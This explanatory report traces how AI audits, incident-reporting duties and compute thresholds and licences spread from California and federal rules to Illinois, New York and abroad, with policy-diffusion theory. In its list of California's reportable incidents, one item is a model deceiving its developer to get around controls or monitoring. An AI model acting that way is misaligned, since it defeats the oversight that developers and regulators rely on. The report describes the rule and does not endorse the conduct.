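# How AI audits, incident reporting and compute licensing spread between countries

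## What are these instruments, and what counts as one spreading?

For most of its history, AI governance consisted of soft law, such as national strategies, voluntary guidelines and international statements of principle, none of which was legally binding. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which compares five early regulatory regimes, places the shift towards binding law after the end of 2022, when generative AI came into wide use. The binding rules include audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models, duties on those companies to report serious incidents, and licences for advanced computing power. Each is a policy instrument, meaning a specific tool of government as distinct from the political aims behind it.

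Some of these instruments now appear in several jurisdictions, occasionally in nearly identical words. One government may have borrowed from another, or both may have faced the same companies and risks and reached the same answer separately.

Most of the evidence comes from ten jurisdictions. The European Union's AI Act is a single law that covers AI across the economy and is enforced with fines. In the United States, the second Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, the main federal AI policy, in January 2025, and the federal government now acts on AI largely through export controls on chips. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York has the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois followed in July 2026, becoming the third state to adopt the same core template,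 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The United Kingdom has relied on non-binding principles and a government testing body, the AI Security Institute. South Korea has a general statute, the AI Basic Act. Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and relies on companies' cooperation. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025. China regulates particular technologies and has had binding measures on generative AI services since 2023.

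### Audits, incident reports, thresholds and licences

In an audit, an outside party examines whether a developer meets a stated standard or keeps its own safety commitments. An evaluation is narrower and tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Auditors may draw on evaluations, but they also look at the organisation: who is responsible for safety, and whether staff follow the company's published procedures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and the audit duty begins a year later.

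Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority, within a set time, about defined harms or failures involving an AI system. California's version is already law in force. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

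- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

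Only the last can happen without anyone being harmed. "Catastrophic" is defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. In California, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If the company and its affiliates together also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must, among other things, publish a safety framework, a document describing how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them. The duty to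 report incidents applies to both groups.

Compute licensing means requiring government permission to ship, host or use advanced AI chips or large amounts of computing power. The newest example is a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Its main requirement is that a supplier get a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP, the measure of chip capability in US export rules) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other restricted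 countries (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

A threshold determines whom a rule covers, whereas a licence is permission to proceed. Under California law, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations takes on legal duties but doesn't need permission. Under the BIS rule, a chip supplier has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will judge applications case by case.

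The two are easy to confuse, partly because licensing rules usually contain a threshold (12 million TPP is one) and partly because a single figure can serve both purposes. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) summarises a January 2025 BIS rule that required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS would presume denial for most of the world. The agency later said it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports. California uses the same 10^26 figure to determine when a company must give the state information.

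Illinois has a registration requirement, enforced by a daily fine, that comes close to being a licence. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a fee paid. It is not a licence because the statement has to list owners, addresses and contact people, and the state agency has no ground under the section for refusing a complete one.

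### Three parts of an instrument

Instruments are easier to compare across countries when split into three parts: what someone must measure or disclose, who receives that information, and what the recipient may then do. A legislature can copy any of these parts and rewrite the others.

The incident reports in California and Illinois show this. The first part is the same in both states, since their definitions of a critical safety incident match almost word for word. The second differs a little. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, while those in Illinois go to both the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. Developers have 15 days to report in California but only 72 hours in Illinois, where the period starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

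The states are similar again on the third part. California's office must review the reports and publish an anonymised summary every year, and it may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. Neither statute lets the office that receives the reports order a model off the market. In each state, only the Attorney General may seek a civil penalty in court, of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois.

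Under Illinois's SB 315, the auditor's report goes first to the company that paid for it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state. The Act penalises a developer for failing to have an audit done or failing to follow its own safety framework, but it does not list an unfavourable finding as a violation. The Attorney General could use a critical report as evidence but would not have to. Even so, an outsider now checks claims that companies had previously made about themselves, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this move from self-reporting to independent verification as the main thing Illinois added.

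Of the three instruments, compute licensing gives the body that receives the information much more power to act on it. The supplier tells the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) where the chips are going and whom the data centre serves, and BIS can stop the shipment.

### Borrowing, convergence and coincidence

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice changes the likelihood or content of another's. This includes a government that watches a neighbour's experiment and decides against it. Scholars usually list four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Policy transfer is the narrower, traceable case in which officials deliberately use another jurisdiction's policy to make their own. Convergence means that policies grow more alike over time, for whatever reason. One possible reason is parallel invention, in which governments develop similar policies without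 influencing each other.

Four kinds of evidence help distinguish borrowing from coincidence. The Illinois Act is unusually well documented and provides all of them except a record of contact between drafters.

The first and weakest kind of evidence that a law has spread is order in time. California enacted its law in September 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, so Illinois could have borrowed from California but not the reverse. Enactment dates can also mislead, because drafters read bills as well as finished laws. An earlier version of California's law, SB 53, required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted version has no such requirement, but the Illinois law does. Illinois may have taken it from the earlier California bill, but the order of events alone can't establish that.

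Shared wording or numbers can be much stronger evidence of spreading, depending on how arbitrary they are. Two legislatures might independently choose a round figure such as 10^26, but they are unlikely to independently choose 50 casualties, $1 billion in damage, $500 million in revenue and the same sentence providing that a fall in the value of equity does not count as loss of property. Both statutes contain all of these. The bills that preceded the Illinois Act also show signs of borrowing. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* had the exact title of California's law and proposed a public computing resource called "ILCompute", where California had "CalCompute". The name "ILCompute" also appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a February bill with the title that the state eventually enacted. Sometimes a text names its foreign source. Under the Illinois General Assembly's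 *SB3444* (2026), another February bill, a developer could have satisfied certain conditions for protection from liability by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements.

Documented contact between drafters is harder to find. A California Legislature analysis names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of SB 53. Advocacy groups like these are an obvious way for ideas to travel between state capitals, but the analysis does not say they were active in Illinois. Ideas could also travel when people change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into effect, lists among its writers one who has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another now at the AI developer Anthropic. Showing that ideas did travel this way would take evidence such as a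 meeting, a memo or a shared draft.

The last kind of evidence is drafters' own statements. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the Act as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". This is direct, and it agrees with the Act's wording. On its own it would need more caution, since politicians have reasons to cite a respectable precedent (it reassures companies that they face nothing new) and sometimes reasons to hide one. For Illinois, the dates, text and testimony all support the conclusion that the Act was modeled on those laws, so the missing record of contact hardly matters, but few cases across national borders are this easy to judge.

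### When the label is the same

A shared name is weak evidence that an instrument has spread from one country to another. The clearest example is a related instrument, the public register in which a government lists the AI systems its agencies use. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, gathered 8,368 records covering 72 countries and reduced the registers' differing forms to 23 comparable fields. Every register included a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, but the other fields varied widely. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, Singapore's had eight and Argentina's had five. Two registers covered risks, and only the US inventory had a field for how a person might appeal.

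Das and Guha then tested whether the registers appeared to have spread from one government to another. For each pair, they divided the number of fields that both registers had by the number that at least one had, which gives 1 for registers with identical fields and 0 for registers with none in common. The average over 120 pairs was 0.53. (The paper refers to 17 instruments, but 120 pairs implies 16.) If governments copy what is current, registers adopted close together in time should be more alike. Pairs adopted within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and the rest averaged 0.504. When the researchers shuffled the adoption dates at random, a gap at least that large appeared about 18 percent of the time (p = 0.184), so chance could easily have produced it. The registers didn't clearly group by geography either. Chile and Colombia were the most similar pair, but the second most similar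 was Mexico and a European repository.

This does not refute diffusion. Sixteen registers make a small sample, and a list of fields does not show who read whose template. Even if Das and Guha had found clusters, they would have counted them only as consistent with diffusion, because governments with similar administrative problems and the same limited vocabulary for describing AI may design similar forms independently. In their words, "schema similarity alone cannot establish borrowing". Dissimilarity does not rule out borrowing either, since officials may adopt the idea of a register and then build it to suit their own ministries. They argue that identifying a mechanism requires evidence of a relationship between adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network or a record of the design decisions.

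The registers also show why it matters which stage of adoption one counts. A government adopts an instrument in text when it passes the rule, in institutions when an office has the staff, forms and budget to run it, and in practice when companies or agencies do what the rule requires and whoever receives the results acts on them. Political scientists call it decoupling when a rule is passed but conduct doesn't change. The US inventory had the longest form, but on average only 54.9 percent of its available fields were filled in, while Argentina's register had five fields, which were complete for every record.

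The AI safety laws are mostly at the first stage and moving into the second. California's legislators chose the 2030 start date in their audit draft because the auditing industry was still too young to do the work, and Illinois has given itself until 2028. Incident reporting is further along, but practice is hard to observe from outside because California exempts the reports from its public records law and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

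## By what mechanisms does a policy move from one government to another?

Researchers who study policy transfer follow individual cases of borrowing. Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, include borrowing from a country's own past as well as from other countries. Their earlier work ranked transfers by how much is borrowed, from copying a statute outright, to combining several models, to taking only inspiration. Legal scholars study similar cases as legal transplants, but are more interested in what happens to a rule after a country adopts it.

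Diffusion researchers study many governments at once. Most later work uses the terms set out by Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 percent to almost 60 percent, and privatisation and open capital markets spread at about the same time. Most political economists had explained such changes country by country, through income, institutions or domestic interest groups. Simmons and colleagues therefore took as their null hypothesis that governments decide independently, which a researcher who claims diffusion has to show is wrong. They gave four reasons why one government's choice might affect another's.

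### Coercion and competition

Coercion occurs when a powerful government, or an international body under its influence, gets a weaker government to adopt a policy it would otherwise have refused, by changing what the weaker government stands to gain or lose. The more powerful party may threaten force, attach conditions to a loan or to market access, or control the expertise on which the weaker government relies. According to Simmons and colleagues, a researcher trying to establish coercion has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they favoured the policy and find the channel through which they applied it. For example, if the International Monetary Fund (IMF) applied the pressure, the countries that adopt the policy should be the ones that depend most on its money.

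Dependence and adoption can go together even when nobody forced the government to adopt the policy. Simmons and colleagues cite work by Vreeland, who argues that governments often accept IMF loans because they want an outsider to impose the conditions. A finance minister who already hopes to cut spending can then blame the IMF for the cuts. A record of the government opposing the policy before the pressure began is therefore better evidence of coercion.

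Large countries can also narrow the choices of smaller ones without making demands. Simmons and colleagues call this "go-it-alone power", a term they borrow from Gruber. His example is Mexico's liberalisation after the United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement, which changed Mexico's position whether or not either signatory had Mexican policy in mind. Because coercion depends on enforcement by someone stronger, *Policy Diffusion* treats it as the exception among the four mechanisms, and some scholars leave it out of diffusion altogether.

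Competition can spread a policy even if no government wants another to change. When one government changes a rule that matters to investors or foreign buyers, such as a tax or a licensing requirement, its rivals lose business or fear they will. They then match the change, even if they would have preferred to keep their old rules. The new rule doesn't have to be good for business, so long as investors believe it is. Simmons and colleagues add that the policy must affect trade or investment, its effects must come soon enough for a government to care, and governments must know who their rivals are.

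Competition differs from coercion in whom a government follows. A country under competitive pressure should respond to its economic equals, such as countries that sell similar goods to the same buyers, rather than to the most powerful state. Simmons and colleagues criticise the many studies that measure only how open an economy is to world markets, because an open economy has no new policy to match if its rivals haven't adopted one. The symposium's article on bilateral investment treaties, which protect foreign investors, provides better evidence. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their main competitors had done so.

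The same article shows why the mechanisms need to be tested together. Countries that drew on IMF resources also signed more treaties, which might reflect pressure. Signing rose in years when the treaties were most strongly associated with incoming investment, which suggests learning. Shared region, language and colonial history made no difference. The article concludes that competition was probably the strongest force, but a study that looked only at IMF borrowing could have attributed the treaties to coercion.

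Competition can also stop a policy from spreading. A government that would like to require audits of AI developers may hold back because the countries it competes with to host them don't require audits. This is also diffusion, but it produces no statute to compare, so counting laws understates how much governments influence each other.

### Learning and emulation

A policy spreads through learning when officials see the results of another government's attempt, revise their beliefs about what the policy does, and adopt it if the revised estimate is good enough. Economists model this revision as Bayesian updating, in which each new piece of evidence changes the probability a person assigns to each competing hypothesis. Simmons and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who is unsure which of several hypotheses is true but leans towards D. After a first round of evidence, the policymaker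 considers C and D equally likely. After a second, the policymaker favours C, with more confidence than before.

C may still be false. Officials cannot collect every relevant case, so they look at famous successes, neighbours and countries where they have contacts. Lee and Strang, in the same symposium, found a more systematic bias in their study of public employment cuts in rich countries. Governments responded strongly to evidence that cuts had helped an economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors had helped, because they judged the evidence by the prevailing economic theory.

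Learning predicts that adoption follows evidence of success, and evidence of failure ought to slow it. In the case of privatisation, Simmons and colleagues suggest comparing growth, investment and deficits in countries that privatised with those in countries that did not, and then checking whether the gap predicts who privatises next. AI rules are too new for much of this. Illinois passed its incident-reporting duty before California had published any summary of incidents, so its legislators could not use one to check whether such reports reveal anything useful. They could have learned that such a law can pass, and how to word one. (Experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions pursue a common goal by different means and compare results, tries to organise learning about effects deliberately.)

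A policy can spread by emulation without evidence that it works. Experts or prominent countries define a problem and its proper solution, the solution becomes a mark of responsible government, and other governments adopt it to belong. The people involved may sincerely believe they have found best practice, but they can't really tell whether it works better than the alternatives, and they rely on theory, rhetoric or what their peers do.

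Simmons and colleagues report two findings that illustrate emulation. Between 1950 and 1970, every country expanded mass schooling, whatever its ideology, political system or level of development. Strang and Chang found that ratifying International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Governments that could not afford the policy ratified the treaties anyway, which Simmons and colleagues interpret more as a sign of the norm's strength than as bad faith.

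The usual sign of emulation is therefore that a government adopts a policy it may not need or be able to carry out, and then implements it weakly. This sign isn't conclusive, because a government that signs under pressure also has reason not to enforce what it signed. Simmons and colleagues propose testing whether membership of professional and campaigning networks, or a shared language, religion or history, still predicts adoption after accounting for coercion, competition and learning. Emulation is then partly inferred from what the other three mechanisms don't explain, so the effects of anything the researcher measured badly will also be counted as emulation.

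Much of the thinking behind emulation comes from sociology. In *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field grow alike even as the people running them try to change them. DiMaggio had seen this in New England, where mid-nineteenth-century venues offered both minstrel shows and Shakespeare readings, then over time standardised their programmes and split into elite and popular venues (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*).

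DiMaggio and Powell name three processes by which organisations grow more similar. Coercive pressure comes from bodies an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when copying someone who seems successful is easier than working out an answer. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train alike and bring the same ideas of good practice to every job. Emulation between governments covers both mimetic and normative pressure. DiMaggio and Powell connect growing similarity with ambiguous goals and uncertain technology, among other conditions. Regulators of advanced AI face both, and copying another legislature's deadline or threshold is an easy way to settle a number that nobody knows how to derive.

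The mechanisms overlap. The IMF coerces governments when it attaches conditions to loans, but its economists also persuade, and a finance ministry may experience both. It is also hard to tell whether a government is learning from a few familiar countries or imitating them. Simmons and colleagues concede both points.

### Why clustering does not prove influence

For each mechanism, researchers look at a different group of other governments: those with power over a country, its trade rivals, successful pioneers or peers it admires. They then check whether adoption in that group predicts adoption in the country. This correlation can appear even if no government takes notice of another.

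Suppose, as an invented example, that the log-odds of a country adopting an incident-reporting law in a given year are −3 + 2x, where x is the share of its peers that already have one. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.) If no peer has adopted such a law, the log-odds are −3 and the chance of adoption is 4.7 percent. If half have, the log-odds are −2 and the peers' influence has more than doubled the chance, to 11.9 percent.

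Now suppose peers have no influence. The log-odds stay at −3 until a shock common to all countries, perhaps a widely reported AI accident, raises them to −2. The chance of adoption is again 11.9 percent. Someone who sees only that adoptions became more frequent once half the countries had acted can't tell whether peer influence or a common shock caused the increase.

The pattern of adoption over time also doesn't establish whether governments influenced one another or responded separately to a common pressure. Simmons and colleagues point out that the spread of democracy and free markets followed the S-curve associated with the diffusion of innovations, in which a few adopt early, many follow in a rush, and adoption then levels off. But a steadily growing common pressure would produce much the same curve, since few governments would act at first, many would act as the pressure grew, and eventually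 few would be left to act.

Comparing countries in the same year is more informative. Under the influence model, a country has an 18.2 percent chance of adopting if three-quarters of its peers have adopted, and a 7.6 percent chance if a quarter have. Under the common-shock model, the chance is 11.9 percent in both cases. Timing also helps distinguish the two models. A shock raises the chance at once, even in countries where no peer has adopted, and the chance falls back if the shock fades. Peer influence lasts as long as the peers keep their laws. A researcher therefore needs exact dates of adoption and of plausible shocks, and a list of each country's peers that doesn't depend on who adopted.

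Shocks rarely affect all countries equally, which makes it harder to tell whether governments influenced each other or reacted to the same event. Countries that watch each other also tend to resemble each other, host the same companies and get the same news. If an accident alarms English-speaking countries more than others, their laws will cluster, which will look like influence. Researchers can address this by measuring how exposed each country was to the shock. They can also find a country that adopted a policy for an unrelated reason, such as an election that happened to change the majority, and see whether its peers then became more likely to adopt it.

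Researchers also have too few cases. To distinguish 18.2 percent from 7.6 percent by the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference), they would need about 150 country-years in each group. Ten jurisdictions over three years provide only 30 in total. Statistical tests of diffusion will therefore have little power for AI rules for some time, and researchers will have to rely mainly on shared wording, drafting records and testimony.

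Influence and outside shocks can also both shape a policy. Simmons and colleagues accept that outside events such as changing world prices affect policy, but argue that governments still have to decide how to respond and look at each other when they do. For example, an accident might create the demand for a law, which would explain its timing, and the government might then copy the text from a neighbour's statute, which would be diffusion.

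### The 2021 criticism of the four mechanisms

In 2021 three researchers objected that the field had assembled its four mechanisms (learning, competition, coercion and emulation) from explanations already in use, without a common theory. "Learning" covers both an official who updates on data and a community of experts who agree on what counts as knowledge. "Competition" combines a stimulus with one response to it, since a government whose policy is undermined by another country's policy can undercut that policy but can also negotiate a joint standard. "Coercion" covers money, organisation and ideas, which belong to different theories of international relations, and "emulation" covers whatever the other three leave out.

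The critics also found the four mechanisms unbalanced. All but emulation, which gives norms the main role, assume that governments calculate their interests, and all but coercion assume that governments have roughly equal standing. In practice, these flaws cause problems with measurement. The critics cite a 2016 review by Maggetti and Gilardi, which found that researchers had used the same indicators for different mechanisms. Geographic closeness, for example, could indicate almost any of them, since neighbours trade, talk, compete and share a culture.

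Their alternative first classifies diffusion by whether governments act on calculation or on shared beliefs and norms, and by whether the relationship between them is equal or unequal. This gives four types. Each type then divides according to whether the process stays within one policy field or involves several, which makes eight pathways.

| Type | Setting | Pathway within one policy field | Pathway across policy fields |
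|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-driven | Governments with equal legal standing | A ministry studies how other countries handled the same problem | A foreign policy sends investors or migrants across the border, and the whole government responds |
| Rights-driven | Governments with unequal legal standing | A higher court or level of government demands compliance | A country changes its policy as a condition of joining an organisation |
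| Ideology-driven | Rival beliefs with equal standing | A transnational advocacy coalition changes how people see the issue | A party wins office and brings in ideas from its sister parties abroad |
| Recognition-driven | One policy with higher standing than its rivals | Experts single out a best practice | Public attention surges, and promoters of a ready-made instrument offer it |

These pathways are more precise than the older list, under which two researchers studying "learning" might look for quite different things. To trace the information pathway, they would look at a particular ministry at the stage when it drafts options. To trace the expertise pathway, they would look for a ranking or a list of best practices that outside experts produced.

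For AI rules, though, the typology has two limits. It was designed for liberal democracies and, by its own account, would need adapting for autocracies, so it doesn't yet cover China and Vietnam. It also bases unequal relationships on law, such as the terms on which a country joins the European Union. A government that threatens to withhold advanced chips from a weaker one is using market power and security interests, which "coercion" in the older sense describes better. The four familiar names are still usable if writers specify which version of learning or coercion they mean.

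### The Brussels Effect

Companies play the leading part, as they do not in the mechanisms above, in the legal scholar Anu Bradford's theory of why businesses often follow European Union rules even in countries with less demanding ones. Almada (2025) sets out Bradford's five conditions for this effect in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) explain what each condition contributes in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, and forecast an effect for parts of the EU's AI rules.

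- **Market size.** The EU market must be valuable enough that a company would rather comply than leave.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The EU must be able to write and enforce workable rules. Clumsy ones would be hard to enforce or needlessly expensive to follow, and good ones may lead customers elsewhere to treat compliance as a sign of quality.
- **Stringent rules.** EU rules must be stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respect. Otherwise companies would have nothing to change outside Europe.
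- **Inelastic targets.** Demand must not fall much when compliance raises prices or removes features. If European customers gave up the product, the market that attracted the company would shrink.
- **Non-divisibility.** Keeping separate versions for Europe and the rest of the world must be impractical or expensive.

The last condition depends on relative costs. Once a company has built a version that meets EU rules, it can sell that version everywhere or maintain a second one. A second version saves the cost of compliance outside Europe, but the company may have to split development early and run two sets of technology in parallel. If the split costs more than it saves, the company applies the EU rule worldwide. The result can differ between duties on the same company, because filing an incident report with one authority and not another costs almost nothing, whereas training a large model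 twice is very expensive.

Whether the AI Act meets the conditions is debatable. Almada doubts that it is always stricter than other countries' laws, because the EU has limited powers over fundamental rights and another country could go further. A company that complied with the Act would then still have to meet that country's stricter rules.

The Brussels Effect is de facto when companies change their products or conduct outside the EU, and de jure when other legislatures adopt EU-like rules. Evidence of a de facto effect comes from what companies sell and do in countries whose law doesn't require it, while evidence of a de jure effect comes from statutes. A de facto effect alone isn't policy diffusion in Simmons and colleagues' sense, because diffusion concerns the decisions of governments. It is also easier to reverse, because a company that follows a rule abroad for convenience can stop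 when the rule changes or when separate versions become cheap.

When companies follow EU rules abroad (a de facto effect), this can lead other governments to write those rules into law (a de jure effect). A company that already bears the cost of the rules at home and abroad has reason to lobby other governments to adopt them, so that local competitors bear it too. Adopting the rules also costs companies less if they already comply. Siegmann and Anderljung list three other routes to a de jure effect. Governments may expect the EU's rules to be good and to suit their own aims, the EU may promote them in international negotiations, or the EU may reward adoption, for instance through trade rules.

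These routes involve several of the four mechanisms. A legislature that copies the text because it expects good results may be learning if it has looked at actual results, or emulating if it hasn't. Trade rewards come closer to coercion if the country can't easily do without them. Almada notes that "Brussels Effect" has also become loose shorthand for any EU influence on foreign law, and in that wide sense it doesn't identify a mechanism. Even the narrow theory predicts that companies will act under certain conditions, so confirming those conditions doesn't show that the companies acted.

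### Who carries policies, and what they gain

Early research on policy transfer concentrated on states, but *What have we learned from policy transfer research?* finds that the field now covers many more actors. *Policy transfer processes and renewable energy penetration* applies a list based on Dolowitz and Marsh's work to Peru, Thailand and Uganda. The list has eight kinds of actor: elected officials, political parties, civil servants, pressure groups, experts and policy entrepreneurs, transnational corporations, supranational organisations and think tanks. *Learning Lessons, Policy Transfer and the International Diffusion of Policy Ideas* (Stone, 2001) emphasises non-state actors who act as "policy entrepreneurs" by promoting ideas.

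International organisations can spread a policy by imposing conditions, doing research and holding meetings. According to Simmons and colleagues, the IMF regards its research as a way to pass on the lessons of countries that liberalised early. An organisation without enforcement powers gains relevance when members write its definitions into law, so it has reason to count even superficial adoptions as successes.

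Experts gain standing, and often appointments, when governments accept their account of a problem. Consultants earn fees, and advice they prepared for one client is cheaper to sell to the next. DiMaggio and Powell argue that consultants and employees who change jobs both spread organisational models. Auditors also benefit from AI law, because each legislature that follows Illinois in requiring an annual audit creates paying customers for them, which is a reason to check who supplied the claim that audits work.

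Campaigners who get a law passed in one legislature can offer its text to others as a finished draft and answer the objection that nobody has tried it. The three groups behind California's SB 53 could do this in another state. Simmons and colleagues observe that campaigners and experts can sometimes influence governments through argument alone, and that they may define the problem as well as the solution.

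Regulated companies have mixed interests in whether a rule spreads. A firm that already complies with a rule gains when its rivals must do the same, and one that operates in many countries saves money when the rules match. Almada notes that the same firms may lobby against EU-style rules if they find them too burdensome or can comply by selling a separate product in Europe. A company's support for adopting a foreign rule at home is therefore weak evidence that the rule is strict, since the company may be supporting the version that costs it least.

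Officials also choose whom to listen to. Many Latin American economists who later liberalised their countries' economies had trained at the University of Chicago. That training may have changed policy, but Simmons and colleagues raise the possibility that governments sent students there because they already wanted to liberalise. An adviser or a borrowed draft may show where a policy came from even when the government decided on its own to look for one.

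## How did one compute threshold pass from a US executive order into state law?

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. By then, California's legislature had put the same threshold into a bill, and it now appears in the laws of three states and in two federal proposals.

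The order was the first government measure to contain a compute threshold, but the idea came from outside government, partly from companies that could expect to exceed one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, records that OpenAI's leaders proposed in May 2023 to start from a threshold of capability or "resources like compute". Microsoft suggested in the same month that a compute threshold might be the best option then available, and several groups of academics made similar proposals before the order.

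### What the figure measures

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of data used to train it can estimate its training compute with a standard formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

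6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This model is well above the EU's line of 10^25 and has used a little over a third of the compute needed to reach the American one. To cross 10^26, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the active part.)

When the laws were new, training a model at the higher threshold cost much more than training one at the lower threshold. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training at 10^25 FLOP would cost $7–10 million and training at 10^26 would cost $70–100 million.

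The two thresholds also have different legal effects. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The European Commission may change the figure as technology advances and may also classify a model using other criteria, such as benchmarks. Biden's order used its figure as an interim trigger for reporting, and the Commerce Department could update it.

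European negotiators had settled on 10^25 before California's first bill appeared in February 2024, so American drafters had two published figures to choose from. Every American text in this lineage uses the higher one, 10^26. South Korea's enforcement decree, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26, but its safety duties apply only to systems that also use leading techniques and pose a serious, widespread risk to life, safety or basic rights. Korean officials may have borrowed the American figure or simply wanted a line high enough to spare domestic companies, and the matching number alone isn't enough to tell which.

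### California's vetoed bill

The wording of State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 is much better evidence of borrowing than the number alone. As he introduced it, the bill set its threshold at "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" and counted both integer and floating-point operations. Pistillo and colleagues quote the same wording from Biden's order. A drafter working independently might well have chosen 10^26, but would have been less likely to include integer operations, since people in the field usually count only floating-point ones.

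SB 1047 also repeated the order's test for large computing clusters, which referred to networking of 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Harned found that the order, unlike the bill, counted only computing power in a single data centre. California's drafters also left out the order's much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

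The legislature added a cost test, so by the time SB 1047 reached the governor, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. By Clark's estimate, a model just above the compute threshold might have cost less than that and fallen outside the bill. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

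Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he objected to the threshold itself. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, reports that he considered the bill too broad and not properly based on risk.

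A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold. As far as the text shows, he had not won the argument about compute, but the duties attached to the threshold had changed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state legislators, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047, moved from liability towards transparency in bills in California, New York and Michigan. A badly placed threshold does less damage when companies above it have to publish documents than when they face new grounds for being sued.

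After the veto, Newsom asked experts for advice, and they wrote the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Ziosi and colleagues trace SB 53's approach to that report. They call the approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies check the claims.

### What New York and Illinois copied

SB 53 kept the phrase about integer or floating-point operations but replaced the $100 million cost test with a revenue test, applying the heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, but under the revenue test a successful developer can't escape the heavier duties by cutting training costs unless it also gets below the compute threshold.

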